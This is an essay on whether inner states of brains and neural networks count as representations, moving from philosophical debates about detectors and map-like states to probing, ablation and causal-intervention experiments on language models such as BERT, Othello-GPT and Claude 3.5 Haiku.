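Suppose a state in your brain becomes active when your friend John appears, and helps you to greet him and to bring him the book he asked for last week. One day you say "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom. It is better to say that the state represents John and you made a mistake than that the state has always meant "John or Tom". Rupert compares the "John or Tom" reading to overfitting in statistics, where a model fits the existing data so closely that it fails on new data.

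Rupert replies to the firing pin example with an analogy from biology. Electrostatic forces help cells copy DNA, and the fact that these forces also operate everywhere else in the universe doesn't make "nucleic acid" a bad scientific concept. Likewise, reliable dependence can play a special role in minds even though it occurs throughout nature. Ramsey told Rupert that his worry was slightly different. He was worried that detectors just pass effects along in a mind, as they do in a gun.

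Rupert answers that detectors do much more than a firing pin, which has only one effect. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges helps you see a table. You may then put your coffee on the table, or push it against the door to keep out an intruder. The same cell is involved in both actions and countless others, and it is useful because it tracks an edge.

This is a good answer, but it depends on how much the rest of the brain does with the cell's activity. Krakauer and Ramsey want evidence about the same thing, so the two sides are closer than they seem. Rupert thinks existing models of vision already supply that evidence, while Krakauer and Ramsey would ask for more. Rupert's third condition is harder to defend. Training a network by backpropagation to switch a boiler on and off wouldn't make its inner states anything more than relays, so his other two conditions have to exclude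 such cases.

*Representation Re-construed* offers another way to count detectors as representations while excluding guns. On this account, a state represents something if that thing regularly and reliably causes it, and if the state has a function in a mechanism that produces an organism's behaviour. Anything counts as an organism if we see it as having goals and behaviour that promotes them, and believe that mechanisms inside it produce that behaviour. Frogs easily qualify, but guns don't, because it is hard to see a gun as having goals of its own. Herbert, a robot that Brooks and his colleagues built at MIT to collect soda cans, is a borderline case. The account also gives a reason to say that the frog's state represents insects and not pellets, since insects matter to the goals we attribute to frogs.

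This is a plausible description of how scientists talk, and it explains why nobody in a laboratory worries about whether firing pins are representations. But it makes representation depend partly on how someone looks at a system, and two people could look at Herbert differently without disagreeing about anything inside it. It also counts too many things as representations. When a frog jumps, nerve signals regularly and reliably cause its leg muscles to contract, and the contraction has a function in a mechanism that produces behaviour. On this account the muscle would represent the nerve signal, which is the kind of result Ramsey objected to.

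Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa take a more permissive view in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*. They argue that nobody yet knows which properties of the brain will explain cognition, so scientists have good reason to use the word "representation" liberally and not to rule out detectors in advance. This is sensible advice for research, but it leaves open whether detectors represent anything.

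### The cup on the table

The simplest objection to requiring that representations track absent things is that perception seems to represent things that are present. When you see a cup in front of you, your visual experience is about the cup and guides your hand to the handle. It can also be wrong, as when the cup looks full but is empty. If anything in the mind is a representation, this experience should be, even though the cup is there the whole time.

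Philosophers who require only that a representation can be decoupled can reply, as with the imagined bagel, that you may use the same states to see the cup and to picture it later. Rupert mentions that some detectors in the visual system play a part in imagination.

On this reply, whether seeing represents anything depends on an extra fact about the brain. Some people report that they can't form mental images, but they see cups as well as anyone else, and it would be odd to conclude that their seeing doesn't represent anything. They do remember what cups look like and where they left them, so perhaps their visual states can be decoupled in some other way. But suppose an animal sees well, usually judges sizes and distances correctly, and forgets each thing as soon as it is out of view. Defenders of the requirement have to say that the animal doesn't represent what it sees. This counts against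 their view, because the animal can misjudge the size of a cup just as we can.

Ramsey and Krakauer could also answer that when we say seeing the cup represents it, we are talking about a person. It doesn't follow that each cell involved in seeing represents something, any more than each part of a car has a destination. That's correct, so the cup is better evidence about seeing as a whole than about edge detectors. But something in the person presumably carries the content of the experience, and the objection doesn't rule out that it works only while the cup is in view.

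### Maps inside the head

Ramsey's favourite examples of real representations are maps and models, and many philosophers now think the best way to meet his challenge is to look for map-like states in the brain, which they call structural representations. Gładziejewski's *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations* (2015) gives four conditions for them.

The first is structural resemblance. At least some parts of the vehicle, and at least some relations between them, must match parts and relations of the target one to one. On a town map, for example, symbols match buildings and "left of" matches "west of", so if the library's symbol is left of the bank's, the library is west of the bank. The resemblance can be partial, so a map doesn't have to show every tree.

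The second condition is that the vehicle guides action, and that the action succeeds because of the resemblance. Gładziejewski uses an example that Ramsey took from Robert Cummins, in which a driverless car has to get through an S-shaped track. Inside the car is an S-shaped groove, and as the car moves forward, a small rudder runs along the groove and turns the steering wheel. The car gets through if the groove has the same shape as the track, and crashes if it doesn't. The groove guides the steering without anyone having to read it, which is how this account avoids the little reader in the head.

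A door key would meet those two conditions, because its shape has to match the lock. So Gładziejewski adds that the vehicle must be at least weakly decouplable, meaning that it can do its job with no causal connection between the target and either the vehicle or the part that uses it. The groove meets this condition because the track doesn't act on the groove or the steering wheel, although it does act on the car's tyres. A vehicle is strongly decouplable if it can do its job while the target has no causal connection with the whole system. For example, the car could carry a miniature of itself and try out different grooves on miniature tracks before setting off.

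The last condition is that the system can detect its own errors. It can do this by noticing that an action has failed and treating the failure as a sign that the vehicle was inaccurate. It doesn't have to compare the vehicle with the world directly, which would require some other access to the world.

Gładziejewski offers these conditions as jointly sufficient, because a state that meets them all is very similar to an ordinary map. He says that they aren't a definition, so something could fail them and still be a representation in some other way. A frog's fly detector may not be much like a map, but that alone doesn't show that it represents nothing. (He also calls weak decouplability a minimal condition, which is hard to square with this unless he means it only for map-like representations.)

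### A smoke alarm that passes the test

Facchin argues that some detectors meet all four conditions. If detectors are only relays, then meeting the conditions can't be what makes something a representation.

The strip in a thermostat resembles the temperature in that it is longer when the room is hotter. One might object that the thermostat doesn't use this resemblance, because it would still work with the lengths scrambled, as long as each length switched the heating on or off at the right temperatures. Facchin replies that the thermostat still depends on a match between the order of the strip's states and the order of the room's temperatures. If the room warms from 18 to 20 to 22 degrees but the strip goes through its states for 18, 22 and 20, it will be in the wrong state at 20 degrees, and the heating will be wrong too.

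This is true, but it only repeats that the strip has to be right at each moment. Someone with a map can compare two routes and pick the shorter one, but nothing in a thermostat compares the strip's present state with an earlier one, so the sequence as a whole doesn't affect what the thermostat does.

Facchin discusses decoupling using robots as examples. One kind gathers cubes into clusters using sensors on its sides. It can't sense what is directly in front of it, so it pushes a cube along for as long as its sensors detect nothing. Another robot, whose control network was produced by simulated evolution, had to keep a moving target in view. When the target was out of sight, a unit that received its own noisy output as input could make the robot spin until it found the target again.

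These detectors do affect behaviour without contact with a target, but it isn't clear that they stand in for one. The robot would spin the same way wherever the target was, so its spinning doesn't depend on a state that carries information about the target's position.

Facchin's example of error detection is a robot in which small networks compare each sense's input with the input predicted from the other senses, and the mismatch drives the motors. The robot learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze, although it had no contact with the reward at the start of each run. Facchin thinks that its detectors meet all four conditions.

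His most interesting case is an imaginary smoke alarm. In an ordinary one, smoke scatters a beam of light onto a sensitive surface, which closes a switch and sounds the alarm. Now suppose that fires in a building also produce a heavy, poisonous smoke that stays near the floor after the fire is out and never reaches the alarm on the ceiling. An engineer puts a capacitor, which stores electric charge, between the switch and the alarm. It charges during the fire and keeps the alarm ringing afterwards. A longer fire leaves more heavy smoke and more charge. If the engineer has chosen the parts well, a ten-minute fire might leave smoke that takes five minutes to clear and enough charge for five minutes of ringing.

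The amount of charge matches the amount of smoke, the alarm depends on this match, and the heavy smoke is not causally connected to the device. For error detection, Facchin adds a timer that silences the alarm unless a heat-sensitive strip confirms that there was a fire. The capacitor now meets all four conditions, yet Facchin thinks it is obviously just a battery that keeps a bell ringing.

Being a stored charge doesn't obviously prevent a state from being a representation. An ordinary computer's main memory stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, and nobody thinks this prevents the charge from carrying content. If a smoke alarm's bell keeps ringing because of stored charge, the charge explains why the ringing continues, but not why it stops at about the time the air is safe. To explain that, we have to mention the match between the charge and the smoke. An engineer arranged that match,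 but this doesn't rule out representation, since maps are representations and people make those too.

Facchin's intuition, if one still shares it, also applies to Haugeland's conditions. The capacitor guides behaviour in place of something that isn't reliably present, and different amounts of charge stand for different amounts of smoke. If the capacitor represents nothing, then standing in for such a thing isn't enough for representation, though it might still be necessary.

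Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, accept Facchin's examples for the sake of argument and suggest three replies. The first is to look for a fifth condition, though they admit that nobody has proposed one. The second is to describe the existing conditions in more detail or treat them as matters of degree. A rat's map of its surroundings has many parts and relations and can be used to find new routes, while a thermostat's resemblance to the temperature is very slight. The third is to accept that the detectors in Facchin's examples are representations. Accepting this doesn't make everything a representation, because Facchin had to add several parts to ordinary detectors before they met the conditions, and a single neuron that fires at a stimulus still doesn't meet them.

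Treating representation as a matter of degree fits the examples best. The capacitor has one varying quantity, and the alarm can do only one thing with it, far less than a rat can do with its map. But this view can't provide the sharp distinction between representations and relays that Ramsey's challenge seemed to require.

### What each side has to give up

The dispute persists because four claims are each plausible, but they can't all be true:

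- A thermostat's strip and a gun's firing pin represent nothing.
- Whether an inner state represents something depends only on what it does in its system.
- The inner states we use to see present things do the same kind of work as the strip and the pin.
- Those inner states represent the things we see.

Ramsey has to give up the claim that edge cells and other parts of vision that work as detectors represent what we see. If all of vision turned out to work that way, he would also have to give up the claim that the states that let you see a cup represent the cup.

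Philosophers who base content on function think that whether a state is a representation depends on its history as well as its present work. If an exact copy of a frog formed by chance this morning, it would snap at flies in the same way, but on their view its detector would have no function yet. These philosophers must also either explain why a gunsmith's purposes don't give the firing pin content or accept that they do. On the organism-receptor account, too, the answer depends on more than the state's work, because it matters whether we see the whole system as having goals.

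Rupert rejects the comparison between vision and firing pins. This is the easiest of the four claims to give up, because it is about how brains work, and what we know about the visual cortex already counts against it. Lee and Calder can reject it too, but if they accept Facchin's examples as representations, they must also accept that an elaborate enough smoke alarm represents smoke.

Those who require a representation to be decouplable also reject the comparison between visual states and the strip, but they do so because only the visual states can work without their targets. They must then accept that an animal whose visual states can't work without their targets could look straight at a cup, misjudge its size and reach for it without representing the cup.

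## What does a successful probe show?

Researchers can read and change every activation in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. They should therefore be better placed than neuroscientists to find out what inner states do. They usually start with a probe, but a high probe score is weak evidence that the network represents anything. The probe may have learned the task with little help from the network. Even if the information is in the activations, the network may not use it.

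### Probes that memorize

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied the first problem in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes sorted words into 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. A probe could score well by identifying each word from the activations and memorizing its part of speech, for example that "cat" is a noun. A high score would then show only that the activations identify the word.

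To measure this, Hewitt and Liang created a control task in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The labels follow no pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
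|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on real parts of speech. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned meaningless labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

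*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. That is true, but it also makes the task a good measure of memorization. A more serious limitation, mentioned in Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is that it's unclear how to build a control task for a property of a whole sentence. A control task that gives each word a random label would expose a probe that had memorized "men" as plural, but not one that only looked at the last word before the verb.

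The experiments and the model are old, but researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it almost unchanged to parts of speech, and Barez and colleagues still teach it in their 2026 survey. Some newer work adapts the control to the most likely shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which inner states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, so they must have been using information besides position. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for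 another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Removing what the probe found

Selectivity doesn't help with the second problem, that a network may carry information it never uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions got worse.

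If a linear probe has weights w, this step removes the direction it found from the activations h:

h′ = h − ((w · h)/(w · w)) w

In the earlier example of a probe for plurality, the activations h are (2, −1, 0.5) and the weights w are (1.5, 0.5, −1). Then w · h is 2 and w · w is 3.5, so h′ is about (1.14, −1.29, 1.07), and w · h′ is 0. Because w · h′ is 0 for every sentence, the probe now gives them all the same answer. But other directions may still carry the property, so the researchers train a new probe on the changed activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common answer.

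When a word is unmasked, BERT predicts it correctly from its last layer 94.1% of the time. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from that layer, which eliminated 264 of its 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 61.9%. When they removed 264 random directions instead, accuracy fell only to 89.7%. BERT evidently uses something closely tied to parts of speech.

By contrast, removing information about phrase boundaries did no harm, even though a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time (always guessing the more common answer would have been right 59% of the time). When BERT had to guess a hidden word instead, removing this information lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. Across the six properties in the study, a probe's accuracy didn't predict how much the removal would hurt performance.

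This doesn't show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries, because earlier layers may have used them. The effect of removing many dimensions is also hard to interpret. To erase fine-grained parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 585 dimensions, and removing that many at random was enough to lower accuracy to 56.5%.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas that many philosophers share into experiments of this kind. Her three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property are:

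1. Information: the activations carry information about the property. To test this, train a probe and see whether it succeeds on new inputs.
2. Use: the system uses this information to do its task. To test this, reduce the information, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output gets worse.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property. To test this, find inputs on which the system fails, change the activations so that probes read the true value from them, and see whether the output improves.

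Harding calls the interventions in the second and third tests "ablate" and "correct". Correcting is a special case of what she calls "modify", which gives the activations any chosen value, including a false one.

The output also has to change in a way that fits the property. Suppose that after "The man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an experimenter has removed the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, both should end up near 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99 times the probability of "were", its answer may be worse, but it still encodes that the subject is singular.

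Leaving everything else alone is the hardest part. Harding suggests training probes for other properties and checking that their outputs stay roughly the same. Nobody can check every property, and she points out that the removal method in *Amnesic Probing* doesn't guarantee this result even for a few. The method also removes only what linear probes can find.

### Grammatical number in three tests

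Grammatical number is one of the few properties researchers have put through all three kinds of test. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) gave BERT sentences with the verb blanked out, such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "goes" than to "go".

For the first criterion, they trained linear probes on every layer, and all of them could decode the grammatical number of a visible noun or verb almost perfectly. At the blank, the probes could decode no number from the input layer, since a blank has none, but by the middle layers they could decode the missing verb's number almost perfectly.

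For the second, they removed number from the activations. Removing it at the noun lowered BERT's accuracy on the verbs by 32 percentage points in the earliest layers, but by only 4 points at layer 8 and not at all from layer 9 on. Removing it at the blank had almost no effect up to layer 8, but lowered accuracy by 29 points at layer 10 and 33 at layer 11. Removing random directions almost never made a difference. So BERT uses the number stored at the noun in its early layers and the number stored at the blank in its later ones.

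Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. At the blank, removing the directions they had found for nouns had no effect. Someone who had tried only this would have concluded that BERT doesn't use number there.

Evidence for the third criterion comes from Giulianelli and colleagues' study of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries an internal state forward from each word to the next. When the network later chose the wrong verb, its state had already carried poorer information about grammatical number at the subject. So the researchers corrected the state at that point and let the network read the rest of the sentence as usual.

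They did this by moving the activations in the direction that most reduces the probe's loss. For a linear probe, one step is

h′ = h − α(p − y)w

where p is the probe's estimate and y the true label, as before, and α sets the size of the step. In the earlier example p was 0.73. If the subject is in fact singular, a step with α = 1 lowers p to about 0.17.

After the correction, the LSTM chose the right verb much more often. Belinkov adds that the LSTM's word predictions in general hardly changed, which suggests the correction did little damage elsewhere. These results are good evidence that the state had misrepresented the subject and that this error had contributed to the wrong verb.

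### Giving a state the wrong value

If a state represents something, setting it to a false value should produce the same mistake that someone with that false belief would make. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should be "is", because it belongs with "skater". A reader who thought the blank was still inside the clause about the officers would choose "are".

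Ravfogel and colleagues found eight directions in BERT's activations that distinguish words inside such clauses from words outside them. They then changed the activations at the blank so that all eight probes would classify it as inside. If a probe already did, they strengthened the activations' component along that probe's direction. Otherwise they reversed the component and made it four times as large, which in the example with three activations would change w · h from 2 to −8. They left the rest of the activations unchanged.

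Probes could detect the clause boundaries in every layer, but the intervention made BERT more likely to choose "are", as predicted, only in the middle layers. The directions probably didn't just encode singular and plural, because all the verbs in the sentences used to find them were in the past tense, where number mostly doesn't show.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches studies like these to Harding's criteria and concludes that they give preliminary evidence that language models represent syntax. That seems right, though perhaps a little cautious about grammatical number, since Hao also found that changing how BERT encodes number changes the verb predictably.

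### What counts as a mistake

The third criterion needs a standard for when a state is wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue for interpretability researchers, points out that methods based only on correlation face the disjunction problem. If a state is normally active for horses but sometimes for a cow at night, such a method can't count its response to the cow as a mistake. The dialogue's answer, like Dretske's, appeals to the state's function, which here means what training optimized it to do. A reader replied that it would be better to look at the system's predictions, so that the system is mistaken about the cow if it confidently expects to see a horse when someone switches on a light.

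Harding's test is closer to the reader's suggestion. It's hard to explain why changing the LSTM's state made the verbs better if the state meant "plural subject, or singular subject in a confusing sentence" and so was right all along. Harding accepts that whether the state counts as wrong depends on which task the researcher has chosen. For a language model the choice isn't arbitrary, because training rewards it for predicting the verbs that people write.

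However, an ordinary thermostat seems to meet all three criteria, much as it met Yetman's conditions. If someone clamps its strip in place, the heating no longer suits the room. If a candle has warmed the strip in a cold room, bending it back to its cold-room position turns the heating on again. A state can therefore pass all three tests without ever standing in for anything absent. This isn't an objection to Harding, who offers her criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than as a definition.

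### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Harding's tests deal with one property at a time. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what it takes for a network to carry out a whole algorithm. Their answer is that changes to the network must have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm. In symbols,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

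L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is a change to the network. ω translates i into a change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into a state of the algorithm. If the equation holds for every change in some suitable set, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Their example is an algorithm with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match (call the result B1), whether the last two match (B2), and whether B1 equals B2. They also describe a small neural network that performs the same task. Two of its hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are equal only if the first two inputs match, so this pair corresponds to B1.

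To test this, we run the network on the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0, where the first two don't match, and save the values of those two units. Then we run it on 1, 1, 0, 0, where both pairs match, but paste in the saved values. In the algorithm, B1 is now 0 while B2 is still 1, so the answer should change from yes to no. The network's answer has to change from yes to no too. Researchers call this an interchange intervention.

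Requiring an explanation to match a model's intermediate steps is stricter than requiring it to match only the outputs, a distinction Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also make in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. For subject-verb agreement, the proposed algorithm might find the subject, store whether it is singular or plural, and then choose a matching verb. To test this, an experimenter could copy the stored state from a sentence about one man into a sentence about several men and see whether the verb becomes singular while everything else stays the same.

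The result still depends on which translations we allow. Geiger and colleagues describe another system in which one part registers whether the first pair match and a second part computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No single part registers whether the last pair match, but they match exactly when the two parts have equal values. If any such combination of values counts as a variable, the system does have a state for the last pair. Geiger and colleagues warn that rules this loose may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

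Harding had already pointed out that pasting in a state from a second sentence shows what the state represents only if the model got the subject's number right in that sentence. The pasted states also come from inputs that the network received. If all those inputs contain the subject, the experiment can show that the verb depends on a stored number, but not that the network could keep the number without the subject.

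### Six levels of claim

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, sort claims about features by how much evidence they need. (Superposition is a network's storing more features than it has dimensions.) Applied to the number of a subject, their six levels are roughly:

1. Representation: some method predicts the number from the activations better than is possible without them.
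2. Accessibility: a stated kind of probe, such as a linear one, recovers the number to a stated accuracy.
3. Identification: researchers have found the actual direction that encodes number.
4. Functional substitution: if researchers rebuild the activations from the features they have found and put them back, the model behaves as before.
5. Causal deployment: changing the feature changes the verb, and does so by the route that researchers claim.
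6. Mechanistic faithfulness: the explanation correctly predicts the results of new interventions that nobody used in constructing it.

The first level uses "representation" in machine learning's loose sense. A successful probe supports only the first two levels, while the interventions on number are evidence for the fifth. Meeting a higher level doesn't guarantee meeting the lower ones. For example, a researcher might change behaviour by pushing activations in some direction without having found the direction the network uses.

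Shi and colleagues also show why a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is absent. Suppose a network stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 on a random 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise. A positive h means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is. This rule fails only when both are present and accounts for about 99% of the variation in each feature. The best linear probe accounts for only half of it, however rare the features are. Someone who tried only linear probes could easily underestimate what the network had stored.

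None of the six levels requires the target to be absent, so a state could reach the sixth in experiments where the target was always in the input.

### A test for decoupling

Suppose a state is active whenever a ball is in view, and researchers train and test a probe only on videos in which the ball is visible. The probe would give the same results whether the state was a detector or a stand-in. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two, and neither would a more selective probe.

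A better test would separate them by hiding the target. Imagine a network that watches a video one frame at a time and moves a paddle to catch a ball, which sometimes rolls behind a screen before it arrives. The test has three steps:

1. Train a probe for the ball's position, using only frames in which the ball is visible. Then fix the probe's weights.
2. Apply the same probe, unchanged, while the ball is behind the screen and the network still needs to know where it is. See whether the probe's answers follow the hidden ball.
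3. While the ball is still hidden, change the activations so that the probe reads a position 10 centimetres to the left. See whether the paddle goes about 10 centimetres further left than it otherwise would. Equally large changes in random directions should not have this effect.

The third step alone wouldn't be enough, because the experimenter would be supplying a state that the network might never produce by itself. The second step alone isn't enough either. If the probe follows the hidden ball but the intervention doesn't move the paddle, the network may be retaining the information without using it. If a network passes all three steps, the same state that tracks the ball in view also guides the paddle when the ball is hidden, as a stand-in must.

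A failure at the second step is harder to interpret. The network may have lost track of the ball, or it may store a hidden ball's position in a different way. Giulianelli and colleagues found a similar change of form in their LSTM. They trained a separate probe at each word and tested it at all the others. The probe trained at the subject did poorly on the words that followed, but probes trained on those later words worked well on one another. The LSTM still stored the subject's grammatical number, but in a different form from the one it used at the subject itself. After such a failure, researchers should train another probe on the hidden cases before they conclude that the network has lost track of the ball. If only the new probe works, the network may have a stand-in for the hidden ball, but it is a different state from the one that responds to a visible ball.

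Lasri and colleagues came close to running the first two steps. They compared probes trained on visible verbs with probes trained on blanks, and found that from layer 6 on, the two kinds of probe picked out nearly the same direction. So BERT encodes the number of a missing verb much as it encodes the number of a visible one. But the subject, which determines the verb's number, was still in the sentence, so a sceptic can say that the state at the blank was detecting the subject.

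To rule out this kind of explanation, researchers need pairs of cases in which the current input is identical but the absent target differs. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen quickly in one video and slowly in another, so that a second later both videos show the same picture of the screen. If the probe gives different and correct positions for the two balls, the network must have kept information from earlier frames, since the current frames are identical. BERT cannot pass this test because it receives a whole sentence at once and retains nothing from the previous one, so identical inputs always produce identical activations.

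## What counts as absent for a neural network?

A frog's current input is the light reaching its eyes and whatever its other senses pick up. For a neural network, what counts as the current input depends on its architecture, meaning how its parts are connected and in what order they compute.

### Input in three kinds of network

An ordinary image classifier takes one picture and outputs a label such as "dog". Every activation is a function of that picture alone. A state for dogs can still be active when there is no dog, because the picture shows a wolf or a statue of a dog. This is the grade called false alarm. The state can also stay active across many breeds and camera angles, which is the grade called constancy. But the network responds to an empty lawn in the same way whether or not the previous picture showed a dog there.

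By contrast, when a recurrent network such as Giulianelli and colleagues' LSTM has to predict the verb after "The men in the park", its current input is only "park". The plural of "men" could be stored only in the state carried forward from earlier words. Correcting that state at the subject improved the network's choice of verb several words later. This is persistence, and because the state led to a verb that suited a word no longer in the input, it's a fair example of a stand-in.

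Transformers, which include BERT and nearly all current language models, are harder to classify. In Pythia-70M, the activations for "park" draw on those for earlier tokens such as "men". The earlier activations never change as new tokens arrive, so a computer can save them or recompute them from the text and get the same prediction.

This process can be described in two ways. If the current input is only the latest token, then the saved activations are a memory, and almost any state with information about an earlier word counts as persisting. If the current input is the whole context (all the text the model has been given), there is no memory, and the model works like an image classifier that takes in a page of text instead of a picture. Neither description is wrong, but the second is safer for deciding whether something is absent, because the model can keep using activations that "men" directly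 caused as long as the word is in the context.

Researchers can make an earlier word absent by cutting off the network's access to it partway through. Lasri and colleagues came close to this when they erased grammatical number at the noun in BERT's later layers. The erasure did no harm because the blank already held the noun's number. If we treat layers as moments in time, the state at the blank persisted after its source was erased. But this all happens in a single pass through the network, so the persistence is very brief.

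### The word is there but the thing isn't

The sentence "There is no cat in the kitchen" is about an absent cat, but it contains the word "cat". If a state for cats is active when a model reads this sentence, the state may be standing in for the absent cat or just detecting the word. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent features of text or of the wider world, and a sentence like this can't settle the question.

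To separate the two, researchers have to vary the word and the animal independently:

| | The word "cat" appears | The word "cat" doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is in the kitchen | "The cat is in the kitchen." | "Something in the kitchen is purring and licking its paws." |
| No cat is in the kitchen | "There is no cat in the kitchen." | "The kitchen is empty." |

A state that detects the word "cat" should be active for both sentences in the left column. A state that tracks whether there is a cat should be active for both sentences in the top row. An experiment that uses only "The cat is in the kitchen" and "The kitchen is empty" can't distinguish the two states.

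Having one state for "no" and another for "cat" also isn't enough to represent that a cat is absent. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that if a network adds up a vector for each thing in a scene, a duck on a capybara has the same representation as a capybara on a duck. Similarly, the sum of "cat", "dog" and "no" doesn't settle which animal is missing. A network could avoid this by transforming each vector differently before adding them. But then the same concept might have one direction at its own word and a different one at the next word. A probe trained on the word "cat" could therefore miss a state about the cat later in the sentence.

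The cleanest control is a target that the text never names and that nobody could work out just from which words occur.

### A board that the text never describes

Othello-GPT comes close to meeting this standard. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small transformer to predict the next move in Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained the model only on lists of moves, such as "C5", from 20 million games of random legal play. They did not give it the rules or any information about the board.

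A disc can change colour many times without its square being named again. The four central squares start occupied, so the model has no tokens for them. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 turns black, although "D5" never appears in any game.

After training, the model's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. When Li and colleagues left every game that opened with C5 out of its training data, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the model hadn't just memorized games. Probes with one hidden layer classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network.

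To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked at least as well for boards that no legal game could reach.

Linear probes had error rates above 20% in this study. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the model stores each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the code for a black disc changes at every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, and adding a probe's direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as expected.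 Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found that seven language models of various designs also learned the layout of the board.

Part of the result still has the same problem as "no cat". Outside the centre, a square is occupied exactly when its token has appeared. Nanda and colleagues found that the direction for "empty" was nearly opposite to what the first layer writes when it copies a square's token to later positions. So "empty" amounts to "not mentioned yet". The colours are better evidence because they depend on the whole sequence of moves.

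The state for a disc's colour has a good deal of constancy, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board. But this constancy depends on the training. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a version of the model trained on championship games predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board.

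Persistence is more doubtful. Othello-GPT mostly has to work out the board afresh from the list of moves, all of which are still in its context. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't keep one estimate of the board and update it with each move for a whole game, because each update would need another layer. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical discussion, describes Othello-GPT as maintaining an internal representation of the board, which suggests something like an emulator that does make such updates. In the second half of a game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, although editing its board representation still changes its moves.

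The colour state tracks the position on the board, although a sceptic can point out that this position is also a complicated property of the list of moves. The model uses this property as a board position. If an experimenter edits the activations to flip a single disc, the predicted moves change to the ones that the rules would then allow.

### Texas without the word "Texas"

The clearest example from a general-purpose language model is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin", though the prompt doesn't mention Texas.

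The researchers approximated the model with a more readable substitute made of 30 million features, and traced which of them contributed to the answer. Features for Dallas switched on features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this explanation, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. This weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead.

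In the most telling test, Lindsey and colleagues took the California features that were active for the same question about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas ones. The model answered "Sacramento", as someone who thought Dallas was in California would. It also had a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin, so the Texas features only partly explain its original answer. The method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of prompts, and the published examples are successes.

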